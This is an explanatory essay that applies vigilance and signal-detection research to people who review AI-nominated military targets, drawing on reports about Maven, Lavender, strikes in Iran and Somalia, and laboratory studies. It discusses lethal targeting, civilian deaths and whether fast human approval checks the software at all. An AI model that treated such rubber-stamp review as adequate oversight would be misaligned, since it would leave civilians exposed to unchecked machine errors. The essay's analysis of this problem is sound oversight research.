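# Event rate and vigilance in human review of machine-nominated targets

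## What does it mean for a reviewer to lose discrimination?

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to stay alert for occasional signals over a long watch. Psychologists began to study it in the laboratory in the 1940s, after British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols wore on. Norman Mackworth tested people on a simulated radar display. According to the National Academies' review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this fall in detections the vigilance decrement, whatever its cause. Many came to think it depends heavily on the event rate, the number of items per minute that the observer has to judge.

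Armed forces use software that picks candidate targets, or nominations, out of imagery and other data. A human reviewer then approves or rejects each one. As the software nominates more, each reviewer may face more events per minute, and vigilance research gives some reason to expect that reviewers will get worse over a shift at telling good nominations from bad ones. No published study appears to have measured this in a working targeting cell (the staff group that selects and processes targets). The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, from professionals who screen baggage and medical images, and from military simulations.

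### The reviewer's task

The best-known system of this kind in American service is Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain that computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each one. The user can select a target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same interface. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a history of the system's development in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, describes two stages of human work. Intelligence analysts review the images that the software highlights, and decision-makers then choose or dismiss targets. A reviewer could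 work at either stage. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports trials in which a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet.

Official statements emphasize the human reviewer's role. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

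A simulation makes it easier to see what a reviewer does from one item to the next. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, put 131 students in charge of four simulated drones for a two-hour session. In one task, each item was a photograph of terrain containing two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile. The two types differed slightly in their dimensions and in the length of the gun barrel. The software put red boxes around the tanks it had classed as enemy and recommended "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize". The participant checked the boxes, then confirmed the recommendation or clicked the other option. Items waited in a queue and expired after 20 seconds.

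A real reviewer may have more evidence than a single photograph, and may be able to ask a colleague or set a doubtful case aside. But the simplest version of the job is close to the simulated one. Every nomination comes with imagery and a recommendation to strike, and the reviewer looks at it, decides, and moves on to the next one.

Some nominations are invalid. The object may be a friendly vehicle, or a building that has changed its use. Defense One (2026) describes an example of the second kind, the accidental American strike on a girls' school in Iran. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Review is meant to catch this sort of error, whether a person or a machine first listed the building.

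### Which item is the signal?

In vigilance research, the signal is the item the observer is there to catch. The software has already proposed the targets and the reviewer's job is to find its mistakes, so the signal is an invalid nomination, just as the signal in factory inspection is a faulty item. A hit is the rejection of an invalid nomination, and a miss is the approval of one. A false alarm is the rejection of a valid nomination. Approving a valid nomination is, confusingly, called a "correct rejection", meaning that the reviewer correctly declined to report a problem.

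Many military studies use the opposite labels because their authors treat the enemy object as the thing to detect. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had active-duty personnel search sonar images of the sea floor while software circled possible threats, and the operator clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each circle. Accepting a correct cue counted towards a hit, and accepting a wrong one counted as a false alarm. The error that matters most for a targeting reviewer is therefore a miss in the terms above but a false alarm in their results. Their misuse rate, the share of incorrect cues that the operator accepted, is a reviewer's miss rate, and their disuse rate, the share of correct cues that the operator rejected, is a reviewer's false-alarm rate.

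The same care applies to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), an experiment on mine detection with automated target recognition, where the signal is a mine. It also applies to the shooting task in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (2019), where the signal is an armed person and "shoot" is the yes response.

### Sensitivity and criterion

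Saying that a reviewer has lost discrimination is a claim about two error rates together. Signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, explains why one rate is not enough.

Suppose each nomination gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. The gun barrel looks a little short, or there seems to be a playground beside the barracks. Invalid nominations produce stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from valid and invalid nominations overlap, because some invalid ones look fine and some valid ones look odd. The reviewer rejects a nomination when the impression passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Performance therefore depends on sensitivity, which is how far apart the two sets of impressions lie, and on where the reviewer sets the criterion.

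Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell invalid nominations from valid ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the reviewer favors neither response, and a positive c means that the reviewer wants a good deal of evidence before reporting a signal. Psychologists call a positive criterion "conservative", which can mislead here because a reviewer who is conservative about reporting problems approves more strikes.

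Some studies use the opposite labels and treat the valid target as the signal. Their hit rate is then 1 − F and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), the new d′ is −z(F) + z(H), so sensitivity is unchanged, while c keeps its size and changes sign. A shift that these studies report as more liberal is therefore more conservative when the invalid nomination is the signal.

### One hundred nominations

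Suppose a reviewer sees 100 nominations, of which 10 are invalid. Early in the shift, the reviewer rejects 8 of the 10 invalid ones and 9 of the 90 valid ones. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = 0.22.

Late in the shift, the reviewer gets another 100 nominations, again with 10 invalid, and approves 4 of those 10, so the misses have doubled. Whether the reviewer has become worse at telling valid from invalid nominations depends on how many of the 90 valid ones they approved.

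| | Early | Late, false alarms fall | Late, false alarms rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid nominations approved (of 10) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Valid nominations rejected (of 90) | 9 | about 3 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 89 | about 93 | 78 |

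In the middle column, the reviewer discriminates as well as before but is more reluctant to reject nominations. In the right-hand column, the criterion has hardly changed, but sensitivity has fallen by about half. The reviewer accepts 4 invalid nominations in both cases, so that count can't be used to distinguish them.

The share of correct decisions is no better as a measure. In the middle column it rises from 89 to about 93 while the number of invalid approvals doubles, because valid nominations are so much more common that a reviewer can gain accuracy just by approving more. This is a serious weakness, and applied studies often use the measure. Wohleber et al., for instance, scored accuracy as the overall percentage of correct decisions. Stanislaw and Todorov list both that percentage and the hit rate alone among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

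A shift in the criterion is no comfort to the people under a wrongly approved nomination, but it has a different cause and calls for a different remedy. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, sets out the rule for the best place to put the cut-off. The reviewer should reject when the evidence favours "invalid" over "valid" by at least this ratio:

β = (valid nominations ÷ invalid nominations) × (stakes of a false alarm ÷ stakes of a miss)

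The stakes of each error are the harm it does plus the value of the correct decision it displaces. In the example, the first fraction is 9. Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas imply that the natural logarithm of β equals c times d′, so β is about 1.6 for the early reviewer and about 5.7 for the late reviewer in the middle column. If both were following the rule, the early reviewer would be treating the approval of an invalid nomination as between five and six times as serious as the rejection of a valid one, and the late reviewer as only about one and a half times as serious. A reminder of how serious a miss is might reverse that shift. It would do little for the reviewer in the right-hand column, who has become less able to tell valid nominations from invalid ones.

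Ordinary vigilance studies face the same ambiguity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many accounts of the vigilance decrement rely only on a decline in detections, which either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion can produce. Measuring false alarms is the obvious way to tell the two apart, but it works badly when there are almost no false alarms. Lapses, in which the observer does not use the evidence at all, further complicate the interpretation.

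The calculation assumes that the impressions from valid and invalid nominations both follow normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful in some tasks. Ten invalid nominations are also too few for one bad batch to show that a real reviewer has lost discrimination. A reviewer whose true hit rate stays at 0.80 will catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight by luck. A reviewer who catches all ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of signals and non-signals before dividing.

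A false-alarm rate is also hard to compute in practice, because someone has to establish which of the rejected nominations were valid, and a cell that has rejected a nomination may never find out.

### What a faster stream changes

"More nominations" can mean several things for the reviewer. The event rate is the number of events per minute, including both signals and non-signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) define it the same way in their historical review, *The vigilance decrement*. Signal probability is the share of events that are signals. The signal rate, or signals per minute, is the product of the two.

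Suppose a reviewer sees one nomination a minute and 10 percent are invalid, so an invalid nomination arrives every ten minutes on average. The stream then doubles to two a minute. If the software is as accurate as before, signal probability stays at 10 percent and an invalid nomination arrives every five minutes. If all the extra nominations are valid, an invalid one still arrives every ten minutes, but signal probability drops to 5 percent. If the extra nominations come from a looser detection threshold and 20 percent of them are invalid, signal probability rises to 15 percent. The event rate is the same in all three cases, but there is no reason to expect the reviewer to behave the same way in each.

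The National Academies note that most studies of event rate hold the number of signals per minute constant, so each event is less likely to be a signal in the faster condition. Any harm to performance might then come from the rarity of signals rather than the pace. Some experiments avoid this problem by keeping the probability of a signal constant. In one that Klein and Feltmate describe, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman presented sounds at 15 or 30 a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so about 1 in 15 sounds was a signal at either rate.

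Signal probability can also change while the pace stays the same. In the simulation by Wohleber et al., the software gave correct recommendations 86.7 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for the other. Both groups saw seven to nine tank images every 15 minutes. If a wrong recommendation counts as the signal, the first group saw about one signal in that time and the second about three.

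### Lower throughout, or falling faster?

Sources often combine two claims about event rate. The National Academies, for example, state that detection is slower and less accurate at fast event rates and that the vigilance decrement tends to be more pronounced. The first claim is about the level of performance and could hold from the first minute. The second is about how quickly performance declines, which in statistical terms is an interaction between event rate and time. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023) uses "event rate effect" in this second, narrower sense.

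Suppose that reviewers on a slow stream start a shift with a d′ of 2.4 and finish it at 2.0. Reviewers on a fast stream might start at 2.0 and finish at 1.6. The pace has then cost them 0.4 all the way through, and the shift has cost both groups the same. Or the fast group might start level with the others, at 2.4, and still finish at 1.6, in which case the pace did nothing at first and doubled the loss over time. Anyone who tested the two groups only at the end would find 2.0 against 1.6 in both cases. A simple equation covers both:

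d′ = a − b × rate − s × time − k × rate × time

Here b is the overall effect of rate and k is the rate-by-time interaction. The loss per hour is s + k × rate, so it depends on rate only if k is not zero.

If only b matters, a commander gains no more from relieving reviewers sooner in a fast cell than in a slow one, and the way to recover the discrimination lost to the pace is to send each reviewer fewer nominations per minute. If k is large, shorter turns help more when nominations arrive faster.

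An experiment on performance feedback, rather than event rate, shows what good evidence for both effects looks like. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), participants worked through ten blocks of 90 items in 18 minutes, and some received feedback. Those with feedback had higher sensitivity overall and declined less over the session. Between the first and last blocks, d′ fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. To make the same case about event rate, a study needs fast and slow groups, d′ for each, and measurements from the start of the session onwards.

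Even then, the two effects can be hard to separate. The National Academies report that under very demanding conditions the decrement can appear within the first few minutes. If a fast stream causes a steep early fall and the first measurement averages over 15 minutes, that average will include much of the interaction, which will look like an overall effect.

The choice of measure can also create an interaction that is not present in sensitivity. If false alarms stay constant and d′ falls by 0.5 in both groups, a slow group that starts by catching 95 percent of invalid nominations will end at about 87 percent, while a fast group that starts at 70 percent will end at about 51 percent. The fast group's detection rate falls more than twice as far, though both groups lose the same amount of sensitivity.

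## How fast do nominated targets reach human reviewers?

To apply vigilance research to a targeting cell, we need to know how many nominations each reviewer sees per minute, and for how many hours. No armed force appears to publish either number. Most public figures measure other things, such as targets struck, decisions a whole staff might make, or the time it takes to pass a target from one desk to another.

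These figures are hard to convert into review rates because only some nominated targets are struck. Software nominates targets, reviewers reject some of them, commanders approve some of the rest, and aircraft or artillery hit some of those. If a person looked at every target, there were at least as many reviews as strikes, but there could have been many times more. The number of strikes also doesn't show how many people shared the work. And when an analyst checks a nomination before a commander decides on it, the same nomination is an event for both people.

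### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known review time comes from the war in Gaza. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 magazine dated April 3, 2024, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source described human staff as often only a "rubber stamp". The source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

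Fortune (2024), summarizing other parts of the investigation, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and that its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. The sources, all unnamed, said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. Fortune could not verify their account.

Twenty seconds per target is a rate of 3 events a minute if the next target is always waiting, but we can't tell from this handling time how often targets arrived. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could do it in less than three eight-hour shifts. So even a list that long may not have given any reviewer a continuous stream of targets.

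What reviewers check matters at least as much as how quickly they check it. If the software had wrongly scored a civilian man as a militant, confirming that he was a man would not reveal the mistake. A reviewer who checked only the target's sex would approve him as readily at the start of a shift as at the end, so declining vigilance could do little to worsen the reviewer's ability to tell militants from civilians.

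The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement that The Washington Times (2024) reported the same day, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts had orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as also saying that Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. If the military's account is right, the 20 seconds may have been one step in a longer process.

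The two accounts could both be true, since an army can order independent examinations and still have officers who skip them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The figure is best treated as one person's description of their own practice early in the war, not as an average for the Israeli military.

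Some nominations may have had no human review at all. The Conversation cites a 2023 report by Middle East Eye in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". Vigilance research does not apply to nominations that no person reviewed.

### Maven and the XVIII Airborne Corps

By one personal estimate, which Bloomberg reported in February 2024, a senior targeting officer using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 1.3 targets a minute instead of 0.5, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The estimate is for a good hour and counts only approvals, so the officer would have reviewed more nominations than this if any were rejected.

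The other figures for Maven describe groups. According to Probasco, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders also hoped that firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, or 16.7 a minute across many people working at once. Probasco counts both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions, so this figure is closer to a count of nominations than a number of strikes would be. If 20 people divided the decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or 0.8 a minute. This division is only illustrative, because Probasco does not suggest that all 20 would be reviewers or that the cell would make all the decisions.

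Much of the old staff's work was not judging targets, so 20 people doing the work of 2,000 does not imply that each reviewer now judges a hundred times as many. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, who said in March 2026 that before these tools people spent about 3 percent of their time analyzing data and 97 percent getting hold of it.

Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they imply that an analyst spends three percent of each hour, or just under two minutes, on judgment. If software took over all of the gathering, the analyst could give each target as much thought as before and still judge about 33 times as many in an hour. So a large gain in speed doesn't prove that anyone is hurrying. But a job once broken up by searching, telephoning and copying becomes an almost unbroken run of judgments, which is much more like a vigilance task.

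C4ISRNET reported in August 2024 that the corps could now complete a "target pass", the transfer of a target from one part of the system to another, in under a minute. This figure doesn't indicate how long a reviewer looked at the target before the transfer.

### The opening of the war with Iran

The largest numbers come from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Baptist News Global puts the total for the first 12 hours at almost 900. These totals average about 0.7 and 1.2 targets a minute for the entire force.

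The news site Hvylya gives a higher figure, retelling a WIRED excerpt from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, reportedly said that American forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 once the system included large language models. CSIS, drawing on the same book, describes the last step as a fivefold increase in targeting speed. The opening day in Iran produced a little over 1,000 strikes, so the 5,000 is probably a capacity rather than a recorded daily total.

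Even a complete log of the strikes would not show how fast people reviewed the targets, because a force planning an opening attack can approve many targets days or weeks ahead and strike them all in one night. During the campaign, reviewers may have had to keep up with events. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in written testimony to a House subcommittee in May that targeting synchronization (matching targets to the forces that will strike them) had gone from taking weeks to taking hours in Epic Fury (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That makes it more likely that people reviewed later targets under time pressure, but it doesn't give a review rate for any of them.

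There is even less evidence for Ukraine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name the country's Delta system among the best-documented foreign examples of AI decision support, but they give no figures for how many items it flags or how quickly people review them.

### Events per minute per reviewer

The table converts each figure. "Unknown" in the last column means that the value can't be calculated without the number of reviewers, the number of rejected nominations, or both.

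| Source | What it counts | Whole group, per minute | One reviewer, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source in Abraham, Gaza, early in the war (disputed) | About 20 seconds of review per target | Unknown | 3, if targets are always waiting |
| One officer using Maven, Bloomberg, 2024 | Up to 80 approvals an hour | Unknown | Up to 1.3, plus any rejections |
| The same officer without Maven | 30 approvals an hour | Unknown | 0.5, plus any rejections |
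| Probasco, 2024 | A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 16.7 | Unknown |
| Baptist News Global, 2026 | Almost 900 targets struck in 12 hours | 1.2 | Unknown |
| CSIS, 2026 | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | 0.7 | Unknown |
| Hvylya, from officials' statements | 5,000 targets a day | 3.5 | Unknown |
| Delta, Ukraine | No figure | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence here shows the working pace of only two people, and both were slow by laboratory standards. Researchers often set the threshold between slow and fast tasks at about 24 events a minute, eight times the pace reported for Lavender. If one person had reviewed every target struck in the first 12 hours in Iran, they would have needed to see about 19 nominations per strike to reach that threshold.

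This makes it hard to apply the laboratory findings directly to a targeting cell, but the comparison is still useful for two reasons. First, both estimates come from people who approve targets, near the end of the process. An analyst at an earlier stage, watching live video of a busy road while the software draws a box around each vehicle, might have to judge far more items a minute, but no public figure covers that job. Second, a laboratory event may be a line or a tone that the observer can judge in a fraction of a second. Three a minute is slow for that sort of item but very fast for deciding whether a person is a combatant (the separate effect of having less time for each item comes up later).

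### How long is a shift?

Information about working hours is just as scarce. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) state in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, a US Army laboratory report on drone operators, that current schedules often allow eight-hour shifts and that operators typically face low event rates during these shifts. Their main worry is underload, where too little happens to keep a person engaged.

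In eight hours, a reviewer would get through 1,440 targets at the Lavender source's pace and 640 at the Maven officer's. There is no evidence that anyone has worked either shift. Drone operators spend much of their time monitoring a flight, so their schedules may not resemble those of a targeting cell, and an eight-hour shift can include breaks, briefings and other duties. The relevant figure for vigilance is how long someone reviews without a break, and that figure is not available for targeting cells.

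In their own simulation, Kelley and colleagues used 4 events a minute for the low-workload condition and 19 for the high-workload condition. Even the slower rate was faster than the pace reported for Lavender. Finding a problem at the high rate in a military experiment does not show that it also occurs at the rates reported from the field.

### What officials and critics say about approval at speed

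Officials describe the human role as intact. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco record a statement in which Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, or even days, into seconds. Stanley testified that the tools "amplify human judgment". CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor or the quality of judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this.

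Witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

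Both sides could be right, because someone who approves every nomination after a glance is still making the final decision. They disagree about whether such a decision is an effective check on the nominations. The claim that a human is always involved can be true at any value of d′, including zero.

The United States has also resisted language that might make the requirement more definite. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US delegation refused the term "human control" in talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American representatives have stressed that the "appropriate" level of judgment varies with the system and the mission. That is sensible, since a crew defending a ship from a missile can't take as long as a staff planning next week's strikes. But such a standard sets no minimum review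 time and no maximum number of nominations per shift.

### The school in Minab

The February 28, 2026 strike on an Iranian girls' school in Minab, which killed 123 children, has become the main example in arguments about human review. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that two senior House Democrats cited the strike and a near-miss over a misidentified ship as examples of AI misuse in an October letter to President Trump. They also asked whether an AI chatbot's advice lay behind the strike, which suggests that they did not know. Just Security notes that it is not yet clear how far AI contributed.

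If software did nominate the school and a person approved it, that reviewer could have been perfectly alert but seen only an old record from when the building belonged to the neighboring base. The fault would then lie in the data. Fading vigilance is a possible explanation only if the reviewer had a recent image showing a fence and a playground, and even then the cause could have been haste or too much trust in the recommendation. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what was on the screen, how long the reviewer looked, and how many nominations that person had already judged.

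### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A before-and-after comparison may show a trend that a single strike can't. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars that The Intercept also published on November 18, examines strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

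At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have led to about 60 deaths, so the greater number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike, to 0.52. If worse review had any visible effect in these data, it might be in this rise.

But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Loosening a near-certainty rule can be expected to raise civilian deaths per strike even if every reviewer stays as sharp as before, because it moves the criterion towards approval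 without changing sensitivity.

The pace of strikes also doesn't fit especially well with the idea that reviewers faced a fast stream of targets. There were 153 strikes in two years, or about three every two weeks. Analysts may have had to judge many detections in drone video between strikes, but Airwars counted strikes and casualties, so its figures don't measure that workload. The analysis supports Shabibi's more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. It can't show that AI caused the increase, much less that tired reviewers did.

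Shabibi also describes a case in which the length of the stream of nominations probably didn't matter. During the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. Whether or not the nomination was valid, the commander was responding to one detection in the middle of a raid, rather than reviewing hundreds of nominations over a quiet shift.

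Better evidence would first require records of which nominations came from software, and even these are hard to obtain. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), a joint investigation with Airwars, examined airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior American official had spoken publicly of using AI to help identify the targets, but when asked about this later, US Central Command said it "did not know".

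## How did event rate come to be linked with declining vigilance?

Norman Mackworth did not vary event rate in the experiments that made the vigilance decrement famous. Researchers turned to event rate in the 1960s, partly because people missed more signals when non-signals came faster, and partly because sensitivity seemed to decline in some laboratories but not in others.

### Mackworth's clock

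Mackworth wanted to find out how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. He used the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. About one step in 100 was therefore a signal.

Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detections dropped sharply after the first half hour in participants who kept watching, but those who took the break recovered fully.

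In two other conditions, participants had something else to attend to during a two-hour session. One group waited for telephone instructions while watching the clock. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but their detection improved sharply when they received a single message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. The other group also watched a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

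Klein and Feltmate count the telephone call, like the rest break, as an interruption, and add that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decrement. The danger-zone result suggests that a stern briefing at the start of a shift is unlikely to keep reviewers alert until the end.

In the clock test, the pointer stepped 60 times a minute throughout, so the results could not show whether a slower rate would have produced a smaller decline.

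### More non-signals, fewer detections

Researchers who followed Mackworth were at first more interested in how often signals came. *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks* (Loeb and Binford, 1968) reports that these researchers usually found that performance was better, and declined less, when signals were more frequent. In 1961 the psychologist W. P. Colquhoun reported that the non-signals mattered too, because detections fell as the total number of events per minute rose.

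H. J. Jerison and R. M. Pickett produced a dramatic example in 1964. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes the experiment. In each event, a bar of light moved to the right twice. Normally both movements were 29 millimeters, but in a signal the second was 35. Sessions lasted 80 minutes and contained 15 signals, whatever the event rate. When events came at 5 a minute, participants kept detecting about 90 percent of the signals. When events came at 30 a minute, detections dropped to 30 percent, and only in this condition did performance decline over the session. (Reece gives the faster rate as 15 a minute, but the signal probability in the same passage fits 30.)

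Jerison and Pickett thought that looking takes effort, and that the effort of looking carefully is wasted unless the event turns out to be a signal. As non-signals multiply, the observer gradually looks less carefully. On this account, a reviewer who checks one valid nomination after another is slowly learning that checking isn't worth the effort.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that pace was responsible. As Reece points out, signal probability was also lower in the faster stream, at about 0.6 percent compared with 3.7 percent. Under the earlier rule for placing the criterion, an observer with unchanged stakes should require a likelihood ratio about six times as high before reporting a signal. Some of the drop in detections may therefore have been a reasonable response to rarer signals.

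Reece put more trust in a 1968 experiment by Taub and Osborne. They found that people detected a smaller percentage of signals at higher event rates, but that the rate of decline over the session did not depend on event rate.

### A stricter criterion or weaker sensitivity?

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to use false alarms to work out what was declining. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory. He strongly suspected that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, and recover after a rest, because their criterion shifts, not because d′ changes.

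Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published supporting data in 1963. In tasks with sounds and with lights, the criterion became stricter over time while d′ held steady. But as Klein and Feltmate note, detections did not fall in this study. That makes it odd evidence about the cause of a decrement.

In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that d′ did fall. The hand of their clock moved continuously instead of in steps, and the signal was a brief pause. White marks divided the clock face into five-second intervals, and participants could report a pause only when the hand reached the next mark. Mackworth and Taylor found the same decline with forced choice, a method in which participants must choose which of several intervals contained the signal. Since they must always choose one, a growing reluctance to report signals can't produce that decline.

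Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965) gives figures for one group on this clock. The pauses lasted 0.17 seconds and came 180 times an hour. Participants detected 70 percent of them in the first ten minutes and 44 percent in the last ten. The false-alarm rate was 1.4 percent in both periods, though it varied in between. By the formulas above, d′ fell from about 2.7 to about 2.0. If participants had merely become more cautious, their false alarms should have fallen along with their detections.

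The false-alarm rate depends on how many chances there were to make a false alarm. A hand in continuous motion does not present separate events, so the experimenter has to choose that number. Counting each five-second interval as one event gives 12 a minute, and counting each 0.17-second moment gives about 350. Mackworth did the calculation both ways, and the decline in d′ was evidently not a result of the method. The absolute values changed a good deal, but d′ fell over the hour by 0.68 on the first assumption and by 0.59 on the second. It also fell in two groups who were free to respond as soon as they saw a pause.

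Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. This time a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, or about 17 times a minute, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Participants judged every flash, answering yes or no and saying whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. This made it harder to explain the disagreement by how often people had to respond. In the 1963 studies, Mackworth and Taylor's participants had made a decision every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's had responded about once a minute or less. The 1965 participants responded more often than either group.

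Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might decline only in tasks that demand difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor had seen sensitivity decline in versions of their task with d′ from 1.0 to 3.0, and the d′ values in Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

### The case for event rate

Jane Mackworth then tested the pace of the background events directly in *Deterioration of signal detectability during a vigilance task* (1965). Her signals were occasional brighter flashes, much like Broadbent and Gregory's. She found that d′ declined when the non-signals came quickly but not when they came more slowly.

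This offered a way to reconcile the earlier results. Broadbent and Gregory's 17 flashes a minute would count as a slow stream, and the continuous clock as a very fast one, since a pause could come at any moment and the observer could never safely look away. But calling the clock fast depends on treating it as a series of very short events. If it were divided into five-second intervals instead, it would have 12 events a minute, a slower rate than in the task on which d′ held steady. Reece also complains that Mackworth's comparison of background rates mixed several variables.

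Loeb and Binford tried to separate the variables by putting 112 students into seven groups, each with its own combination of event rate (6, 12 or 24 a minute) and signal rate. Every student spent an hour on a listening task and an hour on a visual one. In the listening task, the signal was a burst of noise slightly louder than the rest. In the visual task, a version of Norman Mackworth's clock, a spot of light jumped around a circle and the signal was an occasional double jump.

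Event rate had more effect than signal rate. On both tasks, detection fell as event rate rose, especially at 24 events a minute, where d′ was lowest. Unlike Jerison and Pickett's conditions, some groups had the same signal probability at different event rates. When 1 event in 24 was a signal, d′ was lower at 24 events a minute than at 12, so rarer signals can't account for that difference. But on the listening task, when 1 event in 12 was a signal, d′ was higher at the faster rate.

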